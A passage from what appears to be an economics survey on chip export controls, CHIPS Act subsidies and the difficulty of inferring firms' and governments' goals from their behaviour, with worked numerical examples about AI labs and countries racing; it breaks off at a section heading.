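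Miao infers the cost of research from how often the foundries upgraded their technology between 2010 and 2023. Estimates of demand and factory costs show how much profit each foundry would gain from an upgrade. For any assumed cost of research, the model then predicts how hard a profit-seeking foundry would try to upgrade and how likely it would be to succeed. Miao chooses the cost that makes the actual history of upgrades most likely.

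A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. In Miao's model, a foundry that makes effort d succeeds with probability d/(1 + d). If effort costs c per unit and an upgrade is worth V, the best effort gives a success rate of

1 − √(c/V)

A foundry that succeeds half the time must therefore face a research cost, c, equal to a quarter of V, the value of an upgrade. If an upgrade is worth 100 in profit, c is 25. But if the foundry's government also rewards technological progress, so that an upgrade is worth 400, the same success rate implies a cost of 100. An analyst who counted only profit would attribute the effect of government support to low research costs, which is a serious risk with a company like SMIC.

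Miao estimates that a foundry behind the leader pays 22% as much per unit of effort as the leader would at the same stage, and interprets the difference as knowledge spilling over from the leader. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 92%. The model predicts that foundries spend about 23% of their profits on research, and the actual figure is between 18.5% and 28%, depending on how profit is defined. This match supports the model because Miao did not use the ratio to fit it.

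The US CHIPS Act of 2022 created a 25% tax credit for investment in domestic chip factories. To judge whether the credit is too large, Miao compares the gain to American consumers with the cost of the subsidy. The calculation leaves out the foundries' profits because the two leading foundries are foreign, so it does not include Brander and Spencer's reason for a subsidy, which is to win profits for a national company.

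Without disruptions, the United States has little reason to subsidize domestic chip factories, because the extra capacity lowers chip prices around the world while American taxpayers bear the whole cost. During a disruption, the output of those factories stays in the United States, so a higher risk of disruption justifies a larger subsidy. Miao finds that the best subsidy rate is 25% if the risk of disruption is 35%. That subsidy would raise American consumers' net benefit from advanced chips by 6%, with only about a seventh of the gain coming from faster innovation.

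A 35% risk is very high. The model applies it afresh each quarter, so disruptions would stop the chip trade about a third of the time. Miao's baseline risk, drawn from research on geopolitical tension and economic disasters, is 20%. At that level, with technology held fixed and two leading foundries, the best subsidy is 9.4%. With only one foundry, it is 19.7%, because a monopolist builds too little capacity. The 25% credit could therefore mean that the US government is very worried about disruption, or that it wants something the model leaves out, such as a stronger Intel.

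The CHIPS Act also bars companies that take its money from expanding chip production in China. Miao simulates this by preventing the leading foreign foundries from building there and reducing the knowledge that reaches Chinese companies. The ban can backfire because it leaves SMIC without foreign competitors in its home market during a disruption. SMIC then has more to gain from catching up, since mainland China accounts for about 22% of world demand for advanced chips.

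In the simplified example, suppose this protected market raises the value of an upgrade to SMIC from 100 to 144. If SMIC's research cost stays at 25, its success rate rises from 50% to 58%. If the ban also raises that cost to 36, by cutting SMIC off from foreign knowledge, the rate returns to 50%. The ban therefore slows SMIC only if it raises the cost above 36. Miao concludes that the outcome depends on how well the ban limits the spread of knowledge, how large the Chinese market is and how likely disruptions are.

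### Testing the research response

An earlier US rule provides some evidence on whether export controls lead Chinese companies to do more research. In June 2007 the United States restricted exports of dual-use goods that might help the Chinese military. The government had proposed controls on 77 categories of physical goods but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the goods dropped from the list.

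The controls cut affected companies' imports of the controlled goods from the United States by about 90%. The companies bought some replacements elsewhere, but their total imports of these goods fell by 55%. Relative to the comparison group, their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. They applied for more patents in both the controlled technologies and unrelated ones.

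The review dropped goods partly because they had less military use, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues matched companies by size, productivity, past research and other characteristics, the increase in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. The number of patents later granted also rose, which makes it less likely that companies were simply filing copies of foreign inventions.

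Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded too, more than quadrupling their patent applications in the controlled technologies, though from a very low base of about one a year for every 50 companies. Liu and colleagues had to identify suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014. Some of these companies may have become suppliers because they had already developed a replacement, which would exaggerate the effect.

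The 49.1% increase and the 1.2% fall in Chinese electronics research simulated by Ma, Wang and Zhu can both be right, because the study compares affected companies with similar ones, while the simulation covers a whole sector. If the affected companies did 2% of a sector's research, a 49% increase would raise the sector's total by only about 1%, which a small decline elsewhere could outweigh.

The companies in the study also had different reasons to do research. In the simulation, Chinese producers do more research when American competitors leave their market, which fits the suppliers. But the importers were customers of American companies, and in the model, losing a good input raises a customer's costs and gives it less reason to do research. The importers did more research anyway, which suggests that the model leaves out a motive, the need to replace or work around inputs they could no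 longer buy.

The study is less useful for judging whether controls slow China's technological progress. In the simulation, a sector can do more research and still fall behind, so an increase in patents is consistent with the predicted loss. Liu and colleagues did not establish whether the new research raised productivity. They also found that affected companies' sales fell by 3.4%.

Success in replacing the goods controlled in 2007 does not mean that Chinese companies could quickly replace advanced chips. In Miao's data, more than 90% of foundries' upgrades moved them forward by a single generation, and the few larger jumps mostly involved older technology.

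US tariffs take customers away from Chinese companies, whereas US export controls take away their American competitors. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that Chinese companies more exposed to US tariffs filed fewer patents, as the market-size mechanism predicts. A forecast for a trade war with both policies has to account for both responses.

### From lost sales to lost research

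Opponents of export controls often warn that they will leave American chipmakers short of money for research. *Decoupling Risks*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, estimates that losing the whole Chinese market would reduce American chipmakers' annual research spending by about $14 billion, or 24%. That scenario is hypothetical and goes far beyond existing controls. In the mildest scenario, where the companies lose 10% of their Chinese sales, annual research spending falls by about $1.4 billion.

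The calculation is simple. American chipmakers sold about $77 billion worth of chips to China in 2024 and spent 17.7% of their total revenue on research. ITIF multiplied the two:

$76.7 billion × 0.177 = $13.6 billion

ITIF's research estimate is a reduced-form forecast, although ITIF calls its method an economic model. ITIF assumes that companies would keep spending the same share of revenue on research after losing a quarter of their revenue. That share had averaged 18.3% over the previous decade, but no year in that decade included a shock of this kind. ITIF considers the assumption conservative because it expects companies to cut the share when revenue falls. But companies could instead raise the share to stay ahead of foreign competitors that had just gained customers.

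In the long run, research spending in the model by Ma, Wang and Zhu is also a fixed share of sales, and their figures imply a share of about 16% for computers and electronics. Yet in their simulation, even a 100% export tax reduces American research in that sector by only about 1%.

Part of the gap comes from what each calculation covers. Ma, Wang and Zhu count goods made in the United States across a broad sector, while ITIF counts American companies' chips wherever they are made, including many from Asian factories. A 100% tax is also less severe than a total loss of the market. The rest of the gap comes from how sales respond. In the trade model, prices and wages adjust and American producers sell more to other customers, whereas ITIF assumes that every chip kept out of China is a lost sale. If companies could sell half of those chips elsewhere at the same price, the loss of research spending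 would also halve, to $6.8 billion. Companies are most likely to find other buyers when chips are scarce, as the most advanced AI chips have often been.

ITIF may also underestimate how much Chinese chipmakers would gain. It divides the lost sales among other countries according to their existing market shares, which gives mainland Chinese companies only $9.1 billion of the $76.7 billion and South Korean companies $20.6 billion. But if China lost access to American chips, its government would have a strong reason to direct orders to Chinese manufacturers, and the extra revenue would help pay for their research.

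## Whether goals can be recovered from behaviour

Most of the models described so far assume what companies and governments want. An analyst could instead infer their goals from their past choices, a method economists call revealed preference. But different goals can lead to the same choices, so actors that have always behaved alike may respond to a new policy in opposite ways.

In a made-up example, two labs each decide how careful to be by multiplying the probability of a serious accident by the loss they would suffer. Lab A believes it has a 1% chance of losing 100, and Lab B believes it has a 10% chance of losing 10. Both expect to lose 1, so they take the same precautions. After a public test, both labs believe the risk is 5%. Lab A's expected loss rises to 5, so it has reason to take more care, while Lab B's falls to 0.5, so it has reason to take less.

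A forecaster could infer the product of probability and loss from the labs' precautions, but neither number separately, so a longer record of precautions would not have helped tell the labs apart. Economists call this an identification problem, which concerns whether unlimited data of the available kind would single out one goal or one prediction.

As Marschak's Maxim suggests, knowing only the product of an accident's probability and its cost is enough to predict the effects of some policies. A law that doubled the cost of every accident would raise both labs' expected loss to 2. But a fixed fine of 10 per accident would raise Lab A's expected loss only to 1.1 and Lab B's to 2.

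### Choices that affect the future

Labs and governments also consider how today's choices will affect their future position, which adds more unknowns. In 1994 John Rust showed that in models of such choices, behaviour does not generally determine the decision maker's goals. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much more must be assumed to recover those goals.

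Discrete choice models describe decision makers who choose among a few options, such as releasing an AI system or holding it back. The analyst sees how often they choose each option in each situation. Their choices vary because of influences the analyst cannot see, which the model treats as random. In the most common version, the logit model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another measures how much more the decision maker values it. If a lab releases its systems 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so releasing is worth about 1 unit more to the lab than waiting.

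That unit combines today's profit with the value of the lab's future position:

total advantage = advantage today + β × advantage next year

The discount factor, β, is the weight the lab gives to next year. Suppose the lab releases a system 73% of the time, and releasing would leave it in a position worth 2 more next year than waiting would. If β is 0.9, releasing must leave the lab 0.8 worse off today to produce that rate. If β is 0, the lab ignores the future, and releasing must leave it 1 better off today. If a law then removed the future advantage by forcing labs to share their models with competitors, the patient lab (β = 0.9) would release only 31% of the time, while the impatient one would still release 73%.

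Magnac and Thesmar proved that an analyst can recover today's payoffs only after fixing the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences, and the present and future payoffs from one of the options. Whatever values the analyst chooses, some set of payoffs will fit the data perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that those values are right.

Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) report in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that most studies assume a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values. One way to estimate it is to compare situations that offer the same payoff today but different prospects. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that even this comparison is generally consistent with more than one value.

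Hao and colleagues instead use restrictions from economic theory, such as the assumption that a farmer's payoff from a crop does not fall when the crop becomes more profitable. For one group of Iowa farmers, this restriction put the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848.

A safety law that takes effect two years after it passes could provide similar evidence about AI companies. If preparing early brings no profit today, a company that prepares early anyway must care about the future. But a company that waits might be impatient, or it might expect the government to repeal the law.

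### Different goals, same behaviour

Even if an analyst knows the discount factor, a whole family of goals can produce the same behaviour. To construct one, give each situation x an arbitrary number, h(x), and add the following to the decision maker's payoff:

h(x) − βE[h(x′)]

Here x′ is next year's situation, and E is the average over what might happen. The amount subtracted this year for next year's situation cancels the amount added when next year arrives, so over the whole future only h for the starting situation remains. The decision maker is already in that situation, so this remaining amount is the same whatever it does next, and its choices don't change. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, prove that if payoffs can take any form, this ambiguity remains however much data is gathered under a single set of odds linking actions to later situations.

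For example, suppose a government's country is either ahead or behind in AI. Racing for a year makes the country 30 percentage points more likely to be ahead the next year. Whether or not it races, a country that is already ahead is 40 points more likely to be ahead next year than one that is behind. With a discount factor of 0.9, two quite different governments have the same gain from racing:

| | Value of being ahead, per year | Cost of racing, per year | Gain from racing | Gain under a one-year chip control |
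|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing is cheap** | 6.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| **Racing is costly** | 12.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 | −1.4 |

The government with the smaller immediate loss from racing, 0.5, values a lead at 6.4/(1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 10 in total, including the better chance of staying ahead. Its net gain from racing is 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.2. The other government values a lead at 20 in total and has an immediate loss of 3.2, so its net gain is also 0.9 × 0.3 × 20 − 3.2 = 2.2. Their payoffs differ by the kind of shift described above, with h higher by 10 when the country is ahead. In the logit model, both governments race in 90% of years.

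Suppose a chip control makes racing less effective for one year, so that racing raises the chance of being ahead by only 10 points. The government that loses little by racing would still race with a probability of 60%, but the other would do so with a probability of only 20%. An analyst who had seen how each government responded to an earlier control could have told them apart.

A fee on racing would be easier to forecast than a chip control. If the fee lowers each government's payoff from racing by 1, both gains fall to 1.2, and both governments race in 77% of years. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that data can determine some counterfactuals even when they cannot determine the decision maker's goals, because every goal that fits the data gives the same prediction. The fee adds a known amount to the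 payoffs and leaves the odds alone, so the shift still doesn't affect behaviour. A chip control changes the odds, so goals that fit the data equally well can give different predictions.

But the fee has to be in the same units as the payoffs. To forecast the effect of a billion-dollar fee, the analyst would also need to know how much a billion dollars matters to the government compared with the other influences on its choices.

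### Separating goals from beliefs and mistakes

Magnac and Thesmar assume that decision makers know the true odds of each choice's possible outcomes. An analyst can then estimate those odds from past events and treat them as the decision maker's beliefs. This is reasonable for farmers, who have seen many harvests. But nobody has a record of how often advanced AI causes catastrophes, so an analyst cannot use this method to tell whether a lab's beliefs are like Lab A's or Lab B's.

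Competitors can also be wrong about each other. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) reviews models in which firms hold biased beliefs about their rivals, including research on McDonald's and Burger King. An AI lab that overestimates its rivals may rush a release it would have delayed if it had known how far behind they were. An analyst who assumes the lab's beliefs are correct would conclude that the lab cares less about safety than it does.

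One remedy is to ask decision makers what they believe, though they may not answer honestly. Another is to study their behaviour after an event that gives everyone the same belief. In the opening example, if both labs accepted the result of the public test, an analyst could infer from their new precautions that Lab A would lose 100 in an accident and Lab B would lose 10. The analyst could use those numbers to forecast how the labs would respond to a later policy, but would learn them too late to forecast the response to the test.

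All of these methods assume that actors choose well, given what they want and believe. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a goal combined with a planner, the process that turns the goal into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. They ask whether an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation could work out its goal.

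An observer cannot recover an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. The proof is that for any goal, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, since a planner could ignore the goal and produce that behaviour regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help recover an agent's goal, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the agent's only goal is to do exactly what it does, and that it pursues this goal perfectly. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the goal and the planner.

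Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives an explanation that is about equally simple. A lab that competently tries to prevent accidents behaves just like a lab that wants accidents but always acts against its own goals. If a government then introduced a fine for accidents, the competent lab would take more care and the other would take less.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, to infer goals from behaviour, observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions whenever they judge each other's motives. Economists make one when they assume that companies are fairly good at pursuing profit.

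This assumption easily rules out the lab that wants accidents but fails to cause them. More plausible mistakes are harder to rule out. A lab that tests its systems only briefly might care little about safety, or it might care a great deal but underestimate how many faults longer testing would find. Better evidence about those faults would change the lab's behaviour only if it had been underestimating them.

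The same problem arises with governments. Rendall and colleagues found that the United States' repeated loosening of its chip controls was hard to reconcile with a consistent attempt to win the AI race. The US government might not put winning first, or it might want to win but have departments that work against each other. Putting one office in charge of chip policy could lead to tighter controls if the problem is coordination, but it might have no effect if the government has other priorities.

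### Inferring goals when rivals respond

If a lab has to choose before it knows what its rival will do, its choices depend on an average over the rival's possible actions. Suppose the rival races half the time. In the logit model, a lab that races 88% of the time has an average gain from racing of 2. All three goals in this table fit that behaviour:

| Gain if the rival races | Gain if the rival holds back | Average gain now | Average gain after a tax | How often the lab races after the tax |
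|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The last two columns show what happens when a tax of 1 on racing also leads the rival to race only a quarter of the time. If the rival did not respond, the tax would lower the lab's average gain to 1 in every row, and the forecaster would not need to know which goal was right. When the rival does respond, the forecast ranges from a large fall in racing to no change, depending on the goal.

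This is why the reassuring result about fees does not hold for competitors. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, argue that data cannot determine counterfactuals in games played over time, even when data can determine similar counterfactuals for a single decision maker.

To identify the lab's goal, an analyst needs to see how the lab behaves when its rival races more or less often. Liu and Lin calculated how much of this variation is needed. In a game with two situations, two options for the firm and two for its rival, the firm has eight payoffs. Recovering them requires at least three different patterns of rival behaviour and two different sets of odds linking actions to later situations. More of one cannot make up for too little of the other. Even then, the payoffs can be recovered only up to a constant,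 because adding the same amount to all of them would not change any choice.

Recovering a lab's goals takes more evidence when the lab has more competitors. If there are five labs, the one being studied has four rivals, each of which may race or hold back. Liu and Lin's formula requires at least 17 patterns of rival behaviour if every combination of rivals can affect the lab differently. The minimum is 6 if the rivals' separate effects add up, provided that the industry can be in at least five different situations. It falls to 3 if each additional racing rival has the same effect. Simpler models need much less evidence only because the modeller has already ruled out most of the possible goals.

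### Too little variation to measure

Meeting these minimum requirements does not guarantee a useful estimate. Liu and Lin point out that rival policies of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can count as three different patterns, even though they are nearly the same.

Leaving the future aside, suppose the rival of the lab in the last table races 50% of the time in one period and 51% in another, and the lab's measured average gain rises from 2.00 to 2.02. Dividing 0.02 by 0.01 suggests that racing is worth 2 more to the lab when its rival races too. But if each measured gain could be wrong by 0.01 in either direction, the true difference could be anywhere from 0 to 4. If the rival had raced 20% of the time in one period and 80% in the other, the same errors would have left a range of only about 1.97 to 2.03.

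In Liu and Lin's analysis, if rivals' behaviour varies a tenth as much, measuring the effect of one rival takes about 100 times as much data. Measuring an effect that depends on what two rivals do together takes about 10,000 times as much. Rivals act independently in the model, so when each one's probability of racing moves by 0.1, the part of the data that reveals their joint effect moves by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

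Liu and Lin looked for enough variation in US air travel between 2016 and 2019, treating American Airlines as the decision maker and Southwest as its rival. Their data cover 241 routes and 2,204 route-quarters (a route-quarter is one route over three months). Southwest was active in 95.4% of these route-quarters, so there was little evidence about how American would behave without it. In three of the five ways the researchers grouped the data, Southwest's behaviour varied no more than chance would explain.

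American's payoff function had 48 unknown numbers in the main version of the model, and the data could in principle determine 42 combinations of them. But even the most favourable estimate that depended on Southwest had a margin of uncertainty 52.7 units wide, while all of American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Liu and Lin calculate that narrowing the margin to 8.9 would take about 35 times as much information, though they don't mean this as a literal number of extra routes. The data were also consistent with American's payoffs not depending on Southwest at all.

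Researchers studying the AI race between the United States and China have one pair of countries to observe, rather than 241 airline routes. If one country has pursued advanced AI steadily throughout, as Southwest flew almost every route, the other's record shows little about how it would respond if the first held back. A pause by one side would provide that evidence, but governments want to predict the effect of a pause before they agree to one.

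Liu and Lin also assume that a firm has the same goals in every environment they compare. Goals therefore have to stay the same for researchers to estimate them, as well as to use them in a forecast. A short record of a government's behaviour may contain too little variation to reveal its goals, while a longer one may cover several administrations with different goals. An AI company may change its leadership or investors in the same year that its rivals change their strategy, so a change in its behaviour could reflect either new goals or new competition.

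Combining data from several labs can also mislead. Suppose some labs always race and others never do, and the share that race is higher in one year than in another. Rivals' behaviour will seem to have varied, although no lab changed what it did. Liu and Lin warn that such a change in the mix does not help identify anyone's goals. In their airline data, routes and fuel prices differed between the groups they compared, so even their wide margins understate the uncertainty.

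### When known goals leave the outcome open

As in the testing example, an analyst can know the labs' goals exactly and still find more than one equilibrium. Suppose two labs are deciding whether to enter a new market, and each would earn 3 if it entered alone but lose 1 if both entered. Either lab entering alone is an equilibrium, so the analyst cannot tell from the payoffs which one will enter.

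*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) explains how this kind of ambiguity also makes payoffs harder to recover from data. Suppose a set of payoffs implies that Lab A must be the only entrant in 30% of markets, and that either lab could be the only entrant in another 20%. Lab A should then be the only entrant in 30% to 50% of markets. If the actual figure is 40%, these payoffs fit, but so do any others whose range includes 40%. An analyst could get a single answer by assuming a rule that determines which equilibrium occurs, such as that the larger lab always enters, but a new policy might change that rule.

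A record of racing is ambiguous in the same way. In the earlier example of two countries with prizes of 10 and 4, an observer who sees both countries race learns only that each rates the danger, C, below 9. The game could be a prisoner's dilemma, if C is below 2.25, or a stag hunt, in which a treaty has a better chance, if C is between 2.25 and 9. The observer could not tell which from more years of racing on the same terms.

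A country that kept to a slower pace because its rival did would provide much better evidence. In this example, that choice would show that the country put C above 2.25. The analyst would still have to find out what the other country wanted, since the equilibrium depends on both countries' goals. Governments have longer records on tariffs and military conflicts, but goals estimated from those records may not apply to AI.

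### Forecasts that give a range

An analyst who cannot find the correct goal can still work out what each possible goal would predict and report the range of results. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for doing this for a single decision maker. The paper notes that data determine only a narrow set of counterfactuals exactly, but finds that mild assumptions can shrink the range for others.

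The opening example shows how much such an assumption can help. Suppose the analyst knows only that a lab's expected loss from an accident is 1 and that its estimate of the accident risk is somewhere between 1% and 10%. If a public test then puts the risk at 5%, the lab's new expected loss could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, so the analyst can't tell whether the lab will take more care or less. If interviews with the lab's managers show that its earlier estimate was between 2% and 5%, the new expected loss is between 1 and 2.5. The analyst still doesn't know the lab's exact goal, but can now predict that the lab will have no reason to take less care.

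For games, Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, combine four sources of uncertainty:

- There may be several equilibria.
- Some influences on the players are unobservable.
- Several goals may fit the data.
- The sample is limited.

Kline and Tamer used a method that works out the possible outcomes under every goal that fits the observed behaviour, without assuming which equilibrium will occur. They applied it to airlines' decisions about which markets to enter, and all the calculations took less than an hour on a consumer computer.

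If the only evidence about the two countries in the earlier example is that both have raced, a forecast of how they would respond to a treaty has to include both compliance and violation. If each had also matched the other's restraint in the past, the analyst could rule out the prisoner's dilemma. The forecast would still include violation, because the stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which both countries accelerate. But negotiators would have a reason to work on verification, which in a stag hunt can be enough on its own to secure compliance.

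Forecasts can also depend on technical assumptions that have little to do with goals. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, point out that researchers often choose a distribution for the unobserved influences to make the calculations easier. Their method finds the smallest and largest predictions when the distribution varies around the assumed one and the rest of the model stays the same.

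The choice of distribution matters most for rare events. Suppose a government races in 90% of years, and a treaty then adds a penalty of 8 for racing. The government would break the treaty in about 0.3% of years under the logit model's distribution, but in about 0.09% under a normal distribution (a bell curve) of the same spread. Both distributions fit the 90% figure equally well, so an analyst who used only one could misjudge the risk of a violation by a factor of three.

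## Estimating governments' goals from the policies they choose

Governments set tariffs on thousands of products from dozens of countries, so trade policy gives researchers far more choices to study than a race between two countries. Economists have used tariffs to estimate how much governments value the incomes of foreigners and of different groups at home. Political scientists have tried to estimate governments' goals in a similar way from threats and wars. The record of US controls on chips and AI models since 2022 is much shorter, but it is closer to the decisions that AI policy forecasters want to predict.

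### Welfare weights from tariffs

A large country can use a tariff to gain at its partners' expense. When it buys less of a good, the world price falls, so it pays foreign sellers less for what it still imports. Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *A World Trading System For Whom?*, begin by calculating the tariffs that each country would set if it cared only about its own income. In their model of the world economy in 2001, the median selfish tariff is 45%. Most actual tariffs were far lower, and the study attributes the gap to the weight that countries placed on foreigners' incomes:

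actual tariff = selfish tariff − sum of (weight on each partner × that partner's gain from a dollar of extra imports)

If no other country taxed trade, a country that gave all its partners a weight of 0.75 would set a quarter of the selfish tariff, or about 11% instead of 45%.

To find a separate weight for each partner, Adão and colleagues compare tariffs on different goods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's selfish tariff is 50% on both steel and coffee. An extra dollar of steel imports raises Partner A's income by 40 cents and Partner B's by 10 cents, while an extra dollar of coffee imports does the reverse. If the country sets a tariff of 10% on steel and 25% on coffee, the gaps are 0.40 and 0.25:

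0.4 × weight on A + 0.1 × weight on B = 0.40

0.1 × weight on A + 0.4 × weight on B = 0.25

The weights are therefore 0.9 on A and 0.4 on B. The country favours A by setting a lenient policy on the good that matters most to A.

The real calculation covers 28 trading partners, counting the European Union as one and grouping smaller economies together, and 5,113 products. It uses about 435,000 tariffs to estimate 756 weights, one for how much each country values gains to each partner. The average is 0.75, so a typical country sets tariffs as if a dollar gained by a foreigner were worth 75 cents gained at home. All the weights are positive, and the lowest are India's on Thailand (0.23) and China (0.24).

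The average depends on how easily buyers can switch between suppliers, because that determines how much a country could gain from a tariff. It rises to 0.86 if switching is harder than the main version assumes and falls to 0.61 if it is easier. Allowing for governments' wish to help particular groups at home lowers it to 0.60. The pattern across countries changes less than the average, so a forecaster could rely more on the finding that one country favours A over B than on the exact weight it gives either.

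Adão and colleagues also find reciprocity. Countries that give high weights tend to receive them, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.20 for average tariffs. If one country's weight on another is 0.1 higher, the other's weight on it is about 0.055 higher on average, or 0.028 higher among pairs with similar incomes, populations, distances and trade agreements.

The published figures imply that China's tariffs in 2001 gave American income a weight of about 0.64. The study shows the weight that American tariffs gave Chinese income only as a shade on a colour-coded chart, but it was positive. A positive weight cannot explain an attempt to hold China back, which made sense in the trade model of Ma, Wang and Zhu only if the weight was strongly negative. Tariffs on ordinary goods in 2001 would therefore have been a poor guide to chip policy two decades later.

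### What the weights measure

Adão and colleagues call the motive they measure "as-if" altruism because a selfish government could have the same weights, for instance because of world trade rules. Under a rule that lets a country cut its imports only if it cuts its exports by the same value, the country can no longer gain by pushing down the prices it pays, and it behaves as though it gave every foreigner a weight of 1.

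Fear of retaliation can have a similar effect. If partners would punish a country for making them poorer, it chooses the tariffs that are best for itself while keeping their incomes at the level they expect. A weight of 0.75 then means that the country would gain 75 cents by taking another dollar from a partner, if it could avoid the punishment.

Two countries could both set a tariff of 11% when the selfish tariff is 45%, one because it cares about its partners and the other because it fears retaliation. An analyst could not tell them apart from these tariffs alone, but if the threat of retaliation disappeared, the first would keep its tariff at 11% and the second would raise it to 45%.

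Adão and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot simulate weights that respond to events, but they do run simulations with weights they set themselves. In one, the United States ignores foreigners' welfare, while every other country values American income as much as its own and ignores everyone else's. American income rises by only 0.8%, whereas it would fall by 17.8% if the United States lost all its foreign trade. These figures measure how much the United States has at stake, but not how other governments would respond to a US attempt to rewrite the rules.

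The average weight also rose, from 0.75 in 2001 to 0.84 in 2007 and about 0.88 in 2019. A forecaster who treated the 2001 weights as fixed goals would have expected less cooperation than there was.

### Whom US tariffs favour

The same economists used a similar method in *Why is Trade Not Free?* (Adão, Becko and colleagues, 2025) to study whom the US government favours at home. They treated a high tariff on a good as evidence that the government values the people who would lose most from imports of it. They combined US tariffs in 2017 with a model of how imports affect earnings in different industries and states.

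Workers who make clothing, vehicles and metals received the highest weights. Judging by US tariffs, the government valued a dollar for them, on average, 138% more than a dollar for the average American. Location mattered much less. In the three most favoured states, Florida, Vermont and Wyoming, the extra weight was only 7.5%. Favouring some groups over others explains about a third of the variation in US tariffs, and almost all of that third comes from differences between industries.

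Whether an industry lobbied explains about a fifth of the variation in the weights. People in swing states did not receive significantly more weight. An analyst who ignored domestic politics could therefore mistake a US tariff on Chinese metal for hostility toward China, even if the tariff reflected only the influence of American metalworkers.

This study has the same limitation as the first. It measures the weights produced by the political system of 2017, and Adão and colleagues note that it cannot predict how changes such as new limits on political donations would affect those weights.

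### Goals estimated from conflicts

Tariffs reveal little about how far a government would go in a confrontation. Political scientists study this by fitting game-theoretic models to records of threats, concessions and wars. In 1999 Curtis Signorino showed how to build a statistical model directly from a game in which each state anticipates the other's response.

In a simple version, one state decides whether to threaten another, which then concedes or resists. If it resists, the first state either fights or backs down. The analyst works backwards from the last decision. Suppose that states whose threats meet resistance go on to fight in 27% of cases. In the logit model, fighting is then worth 1 less to them than backing down. If their targets resist half the time, resisting must be worth as much on average as conceding. Let V be what a target gains by resisting a state that backs down, and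 W what it loses by resisting one that fights. Then

0.73 × V = 0.27 × W

so the target dreads a war about 2.7 times as much as it values calling a bluff.

Signorino's simulations showed that standard statistical methods can give misleading answers when they don't account for how countries anticipate each other's responses. For example, a strong country may seldom fight because its targets give in, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that strength makes countries peaceful. Signorino also reanalysed a well-known model of war by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman and found modest support for it at best.

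Jeffrey Lewis and Kenneth Schultz added private information to this kind of estimation in 2003. In their game, a state knows how willing it is to fight but its target does not, so the target learns something from the state's threat. They tested their method on simulated crises. Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco later found that such games often have several equilibria, and that the usual methods can then fail to recover the payoffs however many cases the analyst has. They developed better methods and applied them to economic sanctions, finding that as backing down becomes more politically damaging, leaders at first become less likely to threaten sanctions and then more likely.

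Each crisis provides only one outcome, so researchers who study real conflicts combine data on crises between many pairs of countries. They assume that the same formula links goals to measurable features, such as military strength and trade, for every pair. This gives them variation that a single pair lacks, but it cannot show what is particular to the United States and China. There is also no set of past AI crises to combine.

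### When a small change in goals has a large effect

An unchanged policy does not prove that a government's goals are unchanged. In Quah (2025), in *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry*, a government maximises

(1 − λ) × economic performance + λ × national security

where λ (lambda) is its concern about security, from 0 to 1. It divides a fixed budget between two kinds of policy. Both improve security, but one also helps industry, like a subsidy for technology with civilian and military uses, while the other harms it, like a ban on useful foreign investment.

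While λ is low, the government spends everything on the policy that helps industry, and a modest rise in concern does not change this. Once λ passes a threshold, the government also starts to use the harmful policy.

Suppose a government puts weight λ on security and 1 − λ on economic performance, and must choose either a subsidy or an export ban. In this invented example, the subsidy adds 10 to economic performance and 4 to security, while the ban adds 14 to security only. The subsidy is then worth 10 − 6λ and the ban 14λ, so the government switches to the ban when λ passes 0.5. An observer who has seen only subsidies cannot tell whether λ is 0.1 or 0.49. If it is 0.49, a tiny increase would lead to a ban.

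Quah argues that policy jumps at the tipping point even when the government can mix the two policies. The model's assumptions guarantee a range in which rising concern has no effect, but they do not guarantee a jump. If each further shift of money into the harmful policy damages the economy more than the last, the government starts with a little of that policy and adds more as its concern grows. Whether a forecaster should expect a sudden ban or a gradual tightening therefore depends on how the economic damage builds up.

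In Quah's account of two great powers, each matches the other's level of concern, λ. Quah calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will lower its concern first. But if each matches the other, then when one lowers its concern, the other should too, which is closer to a stag hunt. Under either interpretation, λ is no longer a fixed goal, because it depends on what the rival does. Quah's draft does not test the model against data.

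### A government as many decision makers

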